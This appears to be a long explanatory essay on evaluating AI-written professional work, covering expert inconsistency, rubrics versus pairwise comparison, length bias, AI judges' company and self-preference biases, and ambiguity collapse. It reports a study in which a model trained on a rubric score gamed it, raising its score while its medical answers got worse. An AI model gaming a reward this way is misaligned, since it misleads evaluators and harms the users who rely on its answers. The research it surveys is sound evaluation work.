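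*Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that asked surgeons about the same 19 test cases on two occasions. It reports the results only as ranges, but at the midpoints, surgeons reversed about 23% of their answers, and two surgeons would have disagreed about 32% of the time. Roughly 70% of their disagreement could therefore have been inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Disagreement between experts therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they have different values. These medical results don't show how consistently a finance director would judge a memo, though. Borgohain and Mariathas make regrading their top priority for future work on HealthBench.

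**Supplying facts** works best as an experiment. The evaluator gives the facts to a random half of the judges and asks the other half only to reread the memos. Any extra fall in disagreement among the judges who received the facts is then due to the facts rather than the rereading. The HealthBench comparison lacks this control, and the conversations with missing context may have differed from the others in other ways.

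Discussion can reveal an overlooked passage, but it also brings the social pressure that the Delphi method is designed to avoid, which is why the vote afterwards is private. Asking again some weeks later shows whether any change lasted. At NeurIPS in 2021, two committees considered the same papers, and reviewers could revise their scores after reading the authors' replies and talking within their own committee. The correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586, so discussion within each committee did little to bring it closer to the other.

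**Asking for weights** is difficult because people describe their own priorities poorly. Doherty and colleagues report a study in which 40 university staff assigned salaries to anonymous colleagues and stated how much each factor should count. For all 40, weights estimated from some of their decisions predicted their other decisions better than their stated weights did. Yet people can recognise their own priorities. Seven of 11 accounting students picked out their own weights from 40 sets estimated from choices between job offers. An evaluator could therefore estimate each stakeholder's weights from their verdicts and ask whether they endorse the result, much as Lee and colleagues did for food donations.

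The evaluator can then check whether the weights explain the disagreement by applying one person's weights to another's criterion scores. In the settlement case, applying the finance director's weights to the lawyer's scores gives exactly the finance director's totals, so the difference in weights accounts for the whole disagreement. If a large gap remained, the two would also disagree about how well the memos meet the criteria.

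### Studies that have done part of the test

Among studies of AI evaluation, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* comes closest to showing that experts disagree because their values differ. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses on mental health with a rubric they had been trained to use consistently. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where the safety rules are clearer, and least about ADHD, where guidelines are less prescriptive. If vague standards were the main problem, one would expect the opposite. In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent clinical philosophy that fitted their ratings, and these philosophies differed on risk and on how directive a model should be.

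The study concludes that better measurement can't resolve such disagreement. The evidence favours a real difference in values, but people can come up with a sensible philosophy to explain ratings they have already given. Having the psychiatrists rate the same items again would show how much of the difference is consistent. Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how common each philosophy is.

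A US agency that regulates trucking safety went further towards resolving its experts' disagreement. It had noticed that identical violations could lead to different fines depending on the investigator. Starting in 2005, investigators from across the country independently set fines for the same cases, and facilitators estimated how much weight each person gave to factors such as culpability and past conduct. The investigators were surprised by how much they disagreed and hadn't known that their weights differed. They then discussed the weights, tested possible rules in the field and agreed on a formula that the agency gave to all its investigators.

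Doherty and colleagues, one of whom helped run the meetings, present this as a successful way to resolve honest differences of opinion. It did work in practice, and seeing the weights gave the investigators something specific to negotiate. But the investigators had to produce uniform fines, so their agreement doesn't show that they came to hold the same values. Doherty and colleagues also don't report how often investigators would have contradicted themselves, which would have shown how much there was to negotiate.

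Evaluators of AI could start by having experts regrade some of their own comparisons, since this needs no new tasks or judges. GDPval uses 1,980 comparisons for one model, and repeating a tenth of them would take experts a little over 200 hours. If the experts reversed about a quarter of their verdicts, the estimated reversal rate would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

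## Whether adding up criteria captures overall quality

A lawyer whose judgments are consistent can still give a memo high marks on every item of a rubric and then refuse to send it to the client. People who favour rubrics think quality can be broken into parts, scored and added up, so they would look for a missing item or a wrong weight. Those who favour direct comparison think the parts affect one another's value, and that experts never manage to write some of them down.

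Those two objections need different remedies. If the parts interact, an evaluator can keep the criteria and change the formula that combines them, but no formula can account for a quality that isn't on the list.

### When one flaw cancels other merits

Suppose a rubric for the settlement memo checks only whether the memo gives the correct deadline for filing a defence and whether it argues persuasively. If a company that misses the deadline loses by default, good arguments are worthless in a memo that gets the date wrong.

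| | Unpersuasive | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct deadline | 4 | 10 |
| Wrong deadline | 0 | 0 |

In a weighted sum, persuasiveness adds the same number of points to every memo. Here it is worth six points in the first row and nothing in the second, so no fixed weight fits both. Multiplying does fit. If each criterion counts as 1 when met and 0 when not, then

score = deadline × (4 + 6 × persuasiveness)

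Some rubrics give an answer zero if it fails a mandatory criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also gives zero when an answer only partly meets two or more essential criteria.

One criterion can depend on another even when an answer contains no errors. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of ways to grade written legal answers, describes an exam in which question A, worth four points, decides whether question B, worth six, arises. A candidate with a sound argument for answering "no" to A never reaches B. Marking that candidate out of ten unfairly denies them the points for B, but marking them out of four gives full marks for a shorter answer. The same problem arises if a rubric has six points for estimating damages and a settlement memo argues soundly that the company isn't liable.

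A total score can differ greatly from an expert verdict. Nagl describes an experiment from *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) in which an AI judge graded three AI-written judgments for Poland's public-procurement appeals board exam. The AI judge had the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. The AI judge may have missed those errors, so adding up criteria may not explain the whole gap.

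*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested more directly whether adding up criteria captures overall quality. The researchers made small edits to AI answers in 300 medical cases and rescored them with a weighted sum of criteria. Naming an item from the checklist without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it.

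They then trained a small model to maximise that kind of score. Its rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell by more than half on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with over 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Further training runs kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how the criteria were combined.

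| What the model trained on | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 |
| Groups of criteria that must all be met | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 |

Dropping the simple sum recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss, while changing the weights recovered none of it. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) likewise found no consistent improvement from reweighting a fixed set of verdicts, and concluded that the design of the criteria matters more. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes recording which criteria depend on others, so that an answer gets less credit for a step if it missed the prerequisite.

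The medical results probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary evaluation, because training pushes a model toward easy ways to gain points, and most deliverables aren't produced that way. The scores also came from another AI model rather than clinicians, and the comparable score for writing tasks rose by 16.0 points. But developers can train models on a published rubric, so its designers have some reason to worry.

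### JudgmentBench

Rubrics and overall preferences define quality differently, so neither can serve as the standard for testing the other. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *JudgmentBench* by building differences in quality into the work before anyone judged it.

The study used 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, the legal AI company Harvey's private collection of commercial legal work. The tasks include drafting counterarguments to a brief and preparing a checklist for closing a deal. Each has a rubric that legal experts wrote and other experts reviewed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 responses to each task at each of three levels (excellent, good and intermediate). Its instructions set that level for analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience thought the differences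 between levels were realistic for the work of junior lawyers.

The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, but not both. Yang and colleagues ranked the levels by averaging the rubric scores for each task and by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the preferences. The table shows the share of the 30 tasks on which each method ranked the higher level first.

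| Levels compared | Rubric scores | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Good and intermediate | 60% | 93% |
| Excellent and good | 53% | 83% |
| Excellent and intermediate | 57% | 97% |

With only 30 tasks, none of the rubric results differs reliably from the 50% expected from guessing. Comparing was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per judgement, while scoring with a rubric took 4.7.

Single judgements were much less accurate than pooled ones. A single preference favoured the higher level 66.9% of the time, while a pair of rubric scores from one lawyer did so 54.2% of the time. Pooling widens this gap. The study collected about 17 preferences for each pair of levels on each task. A majority of 17 independent judges would be right about 93% of the time if each judge were right 66.9% of the time, but only 64% of the time if each were right 54.2% of the time.

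The rubrics' main problem seems to have been that individual criteria barely separated the quality levels, rather than that their points were added up. When the researchers compared outputs from different levels on a single criterion, the two received the same points about three-quarters of the time. Even between excellent and intermediate outputs, the excellent one got more points in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. Reweighting such criteria could hardly have helped much. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items matched one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. A rubric that mainly checks whether a memo mentions each point will miss how deeply the memo treats those points.

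Adding up criteria did cause problems when GPT-5.4 applied the same rubrics. Higher-level outputs earned more points but also lost more to deductions. Ignoring the deductions raised the share of tasks on which excellent outputs beat intermediate ones from 37% to 83%. With the lawyers' scores, the same change raised that share only from 57% to 63%.

### How much of the preference was for length

The higher-level output was longer in 99.3% of comparisons, and excellent outputs were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. Someone who always chose the longer output would have recovered the intended order far better than the lawyers did.

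To test the effect of length, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again, with a new version of the lower-level output that was longer than the excellent one. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, which gives

70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

where L is the advantage associated with length and Q is the rest. Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the advantage went with length. If length were balanced, the excellent output would win 57% of the time. That isn't far above the 54.2% for rubric scores, which have no similar adjustment.

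The estimate is rough, since the share that doesn't go with length could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 57%. A longer memo may also contain more analysis, and the new versions may have differed in quality as well as length. Still, surface features including length, headings and lists predicted the lawyers' preferences moderately well. An evaluator who relies on comparison should at least report how often the longer deliverable wins.

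### Quality levels and contested standards

A test like this can show whether a method detects the difference its designers intended, but not whether that difference is an improvement. A finance director with ten minutes to spare might reasonably prefer a short "intermediate" memo, and the test would count that as a mistake. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher level 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have read less carefully, or they may have valued brevity.

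The design also leaves out the trade-offs that make professional work contested. The instructions given to Claude raised or lowered all six qualities together, so if Claude followed them, any weighting of those qualities would produce the same ranking, as with memos D and E. Nagl makes the related objection that real legal answers differ in which issues they discuss, a difference rubrics capture well.

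Yang and colleagues tested outputs that were strong on some qualities and weak on others, though only with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The intended winner was the output with the higher equally weighted average across the six qualities. Comparison favoured it 58% of the time, and rubric scores favoured it 45% of the time. But stakeholders who disagree about the weights would not accept that average as the way to decide the right answer.

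When stakeholders disagree about what makes work good, a test would need a separate quality ranking for each of them. The lawyer and the finance director could each describe in advance what would make a memo better, and an AI model could write memos to fit each description. The evaluator could then check whether each person's preferences and rubric scores match that person's ranking.

### Whole systems and single reports

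Another approach is to test whether a combined score predicts experts' preferences. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) did this at the Allen Institute for AI in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, using a benchmark of AI-written research reports on computer science. The benchmark averages four scores from an AI judge, which measure whether a report covers the necessary points, whether its paragraphs are relevant, whether the cited sources fully support its claims, and whether each citation supports the claim it accompanies.

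Five experts ranked reports from six systems, three at a time, on 200 questions. Two experts judged each set, and they agreed on 55.0% of the pairs of reports. If one expert called a tie and the other had a preference, that counted as a disagreement. Hwang and colleagues report that giving half credit in those cases raises agreement to 82.9%. But even half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%, so they must have calculated the 82.9% some other way.

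The combined score, an average of four parts, matched the experts' preferences 51.6% of the time, nearly as often as the experts matched each other. No single part did as well. Coverage came closest, at 47.3%, and relevance was lowest, at 34.5%. This is a point in favour of adding up criteria rather than relying on one.

The score was better at ranking systems than at ranking single reports. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.40 for the six systems' averages and 0.25 for individual reports. The systems' tau rose to 0.70 without Elicit, whose reports the researchers may have put at a disadvantage by reformatting them. Averaging over many reports cancels some of the errors on each one. But six systems make only 15 pairs, so reversing a single pair changes the systems' tau by 0.13.

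Overall preferences were also a poor check on the separate scores. In a smaller exercise, four experts scored particular qualities of reports on 20 questions close to their own fields. The AI judge's coverage score agreed with the experts' overall preferences only 25.0% of the time, but with their coverage ratings 58.3% of the time. Someone who checked the coverage score only against overall preferences might have discarded it. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend validating the score for each quality against experts' direct ratings of that quality.

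The experts also seemed to weigh the qualities differently. One expert's preferences followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage most closely, while another's followed relevance and support for claims. Even if a weighted sum could fit each expert's preferences, the two would need different weights.

### Splitting one judgement into parts

If people struggle to make an overall judgement consistently, breaking it into smaller questions might help. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested this on school essays and on AI answers to detailed instructions. People and AI judges either gave each piece one overall score or scored its qualities separately. The table shows how similarly GPT-4o and the human raters ranked the work, again measured with Kendall's tau. Where the table gives a range,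 it covers several qualities.

| Work | Overall score | Parts, all in one prompt | Parts, one at a time with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First essay task | 0.44 | 0.39–0.46 | 0.47–0.55 |
| Second essay task | 0.70 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Following instructions | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

Splitting the judgement into separate criteria helped on the first essay task, where the overall rubric was complicated, but did not help consistently elsewhere. Scoring the criteria one at a time usually worked better than scoring them together, possibly because an early low mark affects later ones. The study's two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are old models, so newer ones may handle a long list of criteria better.

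The human scores are more direct evidence of whether adding up criteria captures overall quality. For the instruction-following answers, the same experts gave each answer an overall score and marked which requirements it met. The share of requirements met correlated with the overall scores at a tau of only a little over 0.5. Huynh and colleagues point out that a simple share treats every requirement as equally important. The result is therefore evidence against equal weights, and a better-weighted sum might have matched the overall scores more closely.

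### Seeing two answers side by side

When the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* compared outputs, they judged each output as a whole instead of by its parts, and they saw two outputs together instead of scoring one at a time. Studies that vary these two differences separately suggest that seeing both outputs together accounts for much of the benefit of comparing.

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on 654 pairs of web pages that AI models had built from the same request. In the main test, judges saw the pages either one at a time or together, scored them on the same broad qualities, and the page with the higher total won. Although the scores were added up either way, seeing the pages together raised agreement with human experts by over eight percentage points on average. GPT-4.1, for example, went from 60.9% to 70.3%. Judges who saw both pages and picked the better one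 without scoring criteria did about as well as those who scored them. When judges saw only one page, yes/no rubrics worked substantially better than five-point scales.

Comparison without criteria matched the human experts' judgments well, but the experts had themselves used rubrics to decide which page was better. Before they had rubrics, two experts agreed on 65.0% of a sample, compared with about 90% afterwards. Most of the early disagreement was over ties, since agreement excluding ties was already 91.3%.

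Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, studied how native-like AI responses are in 47 language varieties. AI judges graded each response from 1 to 5, either alone or next to another response to the same prompt. Rubrics raised the judges' accuracy, with all five grades weighted equally, by 4.3 points on average for single responses but by only about one point for side-by-side grading. Seeing a second response also helped more than seeing three graded examples. A rubric and a second response both give the judge something to measure against, which may be why a rubric adds less when the judge also sees a second response.

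*CriterAlign* (2026), a study of how well AI judges predict people's preferences between pieces of code, comes closest to separating the two effects. Scoring each answer separately on each criterion and taking a weighted sum predicted 49.6% of preferences. Replacing the sum with a final overall comparison barely changed the result, to 50.3%. Comparing the answers side by side on each criterion raised it to 61.8%, slightly above the 60.4% for a single overall comparison. The side-by-side version also generated its criteria by a different method, which may account for some of the gain.

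Human experts show a similar pattern. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them, on all five qualities. The gain in agreement was among the largest for the overall judgement and smallest for colour. Comparison may therefore help most when a criterion is hardest to define.

Comparing scripts in pairs doesn't always help. Nagl describes a study of four US law exams in which GPT-5's grades closely tracked the professors' when it had their rubrics, and comparing scripts in pairs with the same rubrics brought no improvement. A detailed rubric from the person who sets the standard may be enough of a reference point.

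### Choosing a method for the purpose

Pooled comparisons are the best-supported method for ranking AI systems. They are quick, and they can rank systems correctly even when individual judgements are only modestly accurate. An evaluator should still check whether judges share a preference for longer outputs, and keep each stakeholder group's results separate.

A developer who wants to find out what is wrong with a model needs separate criteria. Judges can still compare two memos side by side on each criterion, and the evaluator doesn't have to add up the results. It is more important to check each score against experts' ratings of that quality.

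A single deliverable, such as a memo, is the hardest to judge because neither comparing it with others nor adding up its scores reliably shows whether it is fit to use. Nagl argues that exam candidates are owed reasons for their grade, which a bare preference doesn't provide, and that the grade shouldn't depend on who else sat the exam. Much the same is true of a professional whose memo a client rejects. The most defensible approach is probably a rubric with a few must-pass criteria, plus an overall verdict from someone who would rely on the work. Nagl suggests giving overall judgement a smaller role, with perhaps a tenth of the points reserved for merits the rubric didn't foresee and a written reason for awarding them. Those points could reward an unexpected argument, but they couldn't be used to fail a memo that gives the wrong deadline.

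Collecting both a total score and an overall verdict also shows where the rubric falls short. If the lawyer rejects a memo that scored 90%, the evaluator can ask why. The memo may have failed a listed criterion so important that the lawyer considers the rest ruined, in which case that criterion should become a must-pass item. Or the lawyer may point to a problem that nobody had listed. If the finance director would have accepted the same memo, the evaluator should ask both for their reasons before changing the rubric.

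## Whether AI judges can apply contested standards

Expert grading is so slow and expensive that evaluators can rarely use it for every deliverable. AI judges are far cheaper. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a software toolkit for grading with AI judges, and one of the paper's tests produced 5,586 verdicts for $130, or just over two cents each.

The usual defence of AI judges is that they agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. This was true of PRBench's AI judges, and GDPval's automated grader came within about five percentage points of the agreement rate between experts. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) trace some of the confidence in AI judges to a 2023 study that reported up to 80% agreement with people. They point out that the study mostly covered cases where a majority vote or a clear preference could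 represent everyone.

### How a judge can match the average and still take sides

Suppose a large panel, half lawyers and half finance directors, compares 100 pairs of settlement memos. Everyone agrees on 60 pairs. On the other 40, all the lawyers prefer one memo and all the finance directors prefer the other. Two experts picked at random will agree on 80% of the pairs on average, because they agree on all the undisputed pairs and half of the disputed ones. Three very different AI judges would each agree with a randomly picked expert at the same rate.

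| AI judge | Agreement with lawyers | With finance directors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sides with the lawyers | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Always sides with the finance directors | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Tosses a coin on disputed pairs | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Suppose every disputed pair sets a legally careful AI model against a commercially minded one, and the two models split the other 60 pairs equally. The careful model would win 70% of all pairs with the judge that sides with lawyers, 30% with the one that sides with finance directors, and about 50% with the one that picks at random. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't reveal the problem, so the evaluator has to measure the judge's agreement with each group separately, preferably on the disputed pairs alone.

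### Favouring one company's models

An AI judge can also favour answers from particular AI companies. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) measured this in *ProfBench*, using 80 tasks divided equally among physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. The 38 experts who wrote the tasks spent 10 to 20 hours on each and could not use language models. They wrote about 15 to 60 yes/no criteria per task and gave each one a reason and a level of importance. Reviewers sent back 41.4% of the criteria for improvement at some stage.

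The experts then marked answers from OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1 against the criteria. For each of these models, Wang and colleagues calculated

bias = share of criteria the AI judge passes − share the expert passes

The "bias index" is the highest of the three biases minus the lowest. A judge that is equally lenient with everyone scores zero, because equal leniency doesn't change the ranking. The table gives the figures in percentage points.

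| AI judge | Bias towards o3 | Towards R1 | Towards Grok 4 | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 1.6 | −1.4 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, mixed effort | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

More reasoning generally made judges match the experts better but also increased their bias, often in favour of o3. Wang and colleagues therefore used high reasoning effort only for physics, chemistry and matters of style, where it helped most. This cut the index to 0.5. Grading half the dataset this way cost $0.70, compared with $41.46 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did equally well overall. They appear to have chosen the mix of effort levels after seeing how each performed on the same answers, so the index may be slightly lower than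 it would be on new ones.

ProfBench also gives a reason to doubt the usual defence of AI judges, because the mixed-effort judge agreed with the experts much less than they agreed with each other. When two more experts marked 1,127 of the verdicts again, agreement among the experts was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.912. The judge scored 78.7% on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts met and unmet criteria equally. For a judge that passes about as many criteria as the experts, kappa is twice that score minus one, or about 0.57.

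The experts probably agreed so well because most of the criteria leave little to argue about. One criterion is whether a memo on a vaccine-funding scheme "states that a breach of IFFIm's liquidity policy could negatively impact" its credit rating. Only 3% of the criteria concern style. The expert who wrote a task's criteria also marked its answers, so the bias index measures whether a judge favours a company relative to that expert's view. It can't show whether the judge favours lawyers over finance directors.

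### Two studies of self-preference

A judge's favouritism matters most when it grades its own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied 12 models that each answered the same requests and then graded all the answers. Their measure uses only criteria that an answer fails:

self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that a judge passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

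A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. In the first experiment, simple programs could check every criterion, such as an instruction to use no commas. Eleven of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above it. In the second experiment, the judges assessed whether code passed particular tests, and eight had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20, although it judged 97% of the tests correctly.

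One explanation is that GPT-5 makes subtler mistakes, which any judge would find hard to catch. Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing answers of similar difficulty, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. Another possible explanation is that a model misunderstands a problem in the same way when writing code and when grading it. That would raise the ratio even if the judge didn't favour its own style, and the evaluation would be just as misleading.

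The evidence that AI judges favour their own answers is weaker for professional judgement. On HealthBench's medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than its general leniency would explain, and the small model Gemma 4B gave itself almost 11 more. Several judges, including both Llama models, showed no self-preference. The reference was a majority vote of five AI judges, so some of GPT-5's apparent self-preference may come from cases where it was right and the vote was wrong. Self-preference was stronger for criteria that deduct points and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals.

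*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found no such effect four months later. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams at three levels of reasoning effort, then graded all the answers. The table shows the average share of full marks.

| Judge | Luna's answers | Sonnet's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 0.874 | 0.886 |
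| Sonnet | 0.861 | 0.864 |

Both judges gave Sonnet's answers slightly higher marks than Luna's, and Luna did so by the larger margin. If each judge favoured its own answers, Luna would have given its own the higher marks.

The results most likely differ because Lin's judges had an official answer to check against for 16 of the 24 questions. When Lin regraded half of the questions without the detailed criteria but with any official answer, reliability barely changed, going from 0.880 to 0.888 on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable. Removing the official answer too cut reliability to 0.628 and inflated the scores. Pombal and colleagues' coding criteria were objective, but their judges had no official answer and had to work out for themselves whether the code would pass.

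The two studies also used different measures, and a high self-preference ratio can produce only a small difference in average scores. Suppose models' answers meet 87% of their criteria, close to the average mark in Lin's study, and a judge wrongly passes 15% of the criteria its own answers fail but only 10% of those other models' answers fail. Its self-preference ratio is 1.5, but the average scores it gives differ by only 0.13 × 0.05, or 0.65 percentage points, which a study of 24 questions could easily miss. Lin also acknowledges that two model families are too few to rule out self-preference in general, and some of Pombal and colleagues' judges didn't show it either.

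A settlement memo has no official answer, so grading one probably resembles the conditions in which Pombal and colleagues found the problem. Lin's essay questions are the closest match, and the AI judges hardly distinguished between the writers of those essays, whatever guidance they had. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to assess prose. Without human markers, Lin couldn't tell which.

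Using several judges is the standard precaution. In Pombal and colleagues' test with simple instructions, a majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Adding weaker judges can also lower accuracy. When Rao and Callison-Burch combined Gemini 3 Flash with two weaker models on a set of chatbot conversations, accuracy fell from 60.4% to 57.1%.

Dropping the criteria on which judges disagree also reduced self-preference. Dropping them may be fine for instructions about commas, but in contested work it risks removing the criteria that stakeholders most need to discuss.

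### Two judges with the same rubric

AI judges from different companies can apply the same rubric quite differently. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports from three AI research systems on 65 questions, using 931 criteria written by experienced AI researchers. The two judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time (kappa = 0.532). The table breaks down their agreement by each criterion's importance.

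| System that wrote the reports | Minor criteria | Supporting | Core | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.417 | 0.389 | 0.314 | 0.398 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.412 | 0.542 | 0.558 | 0.497 |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 0.569 | 0.707 | 0.644 | 0.654 |
| All three | 0.477 | 0.566 | 0.532 | 0.532 |

Judges agreed only slightly less on minor criteria than on more important ones, and they agreed no better on core criteria than on supporting ones.

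Both judges ranked Gemini DeepResearch highest, but they agreed least about its reports. Part of the low agreement comes from the correction for chance. The judges agreed on 77.2% of core criteria for Gemini's reports, but they would have agreed on about 67% by chance because the reports met most of the criteria. Even without the correction, agreement was lowest for Gemini and highest for Grok, the weakest system. GDPval's human experts also agreed most about the weakest models. If the pattern holds, AI judges will become less consistent as the work they grade improves.

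Strictness explains many of the disagreements. In 75% of them, Gemini 3 Flash passed a criterion that Sonnet failed. Subtracting a fixed amount from Gemini 3 Flash's scores wouldn't correct this, because the judges' average scores differed by 15 percentage points for OpenAI's reports and only 4 for Grok's. The judges produced the same overall ranking of the three systems, but their rankings matched on only 15 of the 65 questions. The Gemini system's lead over OpenAI's was statistically significant with Sonnet as the judge but not with Gemini 3 Flash. No experts checked the disputed verdicts, so the results don't show which judge was closer to the researchers' intentions.

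### Silent choices between readings

Agreement between AI judges can be a problem too. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a language model applies one reading of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the people who would normally argue about it. For example, a rubric might include the criterion that a settlement memo is "commercially useful", which could mean that it minimises the expected cost, protects this quarter's cash or keeps an important customer. An AI judge that returns "yes" has applied one of these meanings, or some mixture of them, and the verdict doesn't show which.

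Human graders also make such choices. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that these choices are more worrying when AI models make them, because one model can apply its reading to a huge number of cases, people tend to treat its answer as final, and there is usually no appeal procedure. If every AI judge adopts the same reading, their agreement makes a debatable choice look like a fact, so a high kappa between them doesn't show that the criterion is clear.

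An evaluator can choose between competing meanings of "commercially useful" by defining it as minimising expected cost, but the boundary can still be vague, since a memo might estimate some costs well and ignore others. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation process in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to human policymakers, who may need to rewrite the policy. The same check would work for rubrics and take little effort. It would miss cases where the judge applies the same narrow reading to every paraphrase, so an evaluator should also try definitions that deliberately conflict. If a memo passes under one stakeholder's definition and fails under another's, the evaluator can report both verdicts.

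Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer a conceptual argument and don't measure how often ambiguity collapse happens. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* provides some experimental evidence. Radharapu and colleagues collected questions with two defensible answers, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, along with moral dilemmas, political controversies and unsolved scientific questions. They tested five models from 2023 and 2024 in several roles:

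- As an answerer, the model could agree, disagree or say that the question was debatable.
- As a judge of pairs, it read a short argument for each side and chose the better one or called a tie.
- As a judge of single answers, it gave each argument a score from 0 to 10, and equal scores counted as neutral.

Models that stayed neutral when answering often took a side when judging. All the models became less neutral when they judged arguments in pairs. Results were more mixed when they scored each argument separately, and some models became more neutral on certain kinds of question. A debate between two copies of a model, with a third copy as judge, also usually reduced neutrality.

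Choosing a winner can be correct, because one argument may be better written. The judges responded to the quality of reasoning and presentation, and often called a tie when both arguments were strong. But on questions where the researchers knew how people's answers split, the more decisive judges matched that split less well. A chatbot's balanced answer about whether to apologise in a settlement is therefore poor evidence that the same model will judge two memos evenly. Newer models may behave differently, and an evaluator can run the same test on any judge before using it.

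In an early trial, GPT-4o usually picked a side unless the prompt explicitly offered a neutral answer. Evaluators should therefore give an AI judge the options of declaring a tie or answering that the verdict depends on the reader's priorities, and should count those answers separately.

### Asking a judge to play each stakeholder

If one AI judge can't represent every stakeholder, an evaluator might prompt it to grade each memo three times, as a lawyer, a finance director and a communications head. This is inexpensive, produces a separate verdict for each role, and requires the evaluator to name the stakeholders. However, the verdicts may not match those of real people in these roles.

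Models seem to predict a person's judgments better when they have more information about that person. Radharapu and colleagues cite research in which models given hours of interview material about a person predicted that person's later responses with up to 85% accuracy, though they also cite a study that found such simulations fragile. AI judges of business ideas usually matched an expert best when they had that expert's past scores. A job title gives a model much less information about a person, as group membership did in jury learning.

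Prompting a model with "you are a finance director" can itself cause ambiguity collapse. Finance directors disagree, but the model has to simulate one type and may simulate the same one every time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite research showing that language models disproportionately reflect the opinions of particular demographic and ideological groups. A simulated panel could therefore look more varied than it is.

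A convincing explanation does not show that the simulation is accurate either. In Radharapu and colleagues' experiments, models wrote persuasive arguments for whichever side the researchers assigned. A model can likewise write a plausible complaint from a finance director's perspective about a memo that most finance directors would accept.

These studies don't test whether a model given a job title judges professional work as people in that job would. An evaluator could test this by comparing the model's verdicts with a modest number of real ones, again concentrating on disputed pairs. Until a simulation passes, it is probably more useful for suggesting criteria and objections for real stakeholders to consider than for replacing their verdicts.

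### When the score becomes a training target

Developers also use AI judges' scores to train models, a practice that gives a model a reason to find the judge's mistakes. Training with rubric rewards usually works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request.
2. An AI judge checks each answer against the rubric.
3. A formula turns the verdicts into a score, called the reward.
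4. The training process makes answers with higher rewards more likely, then repeats these steps with new requests.

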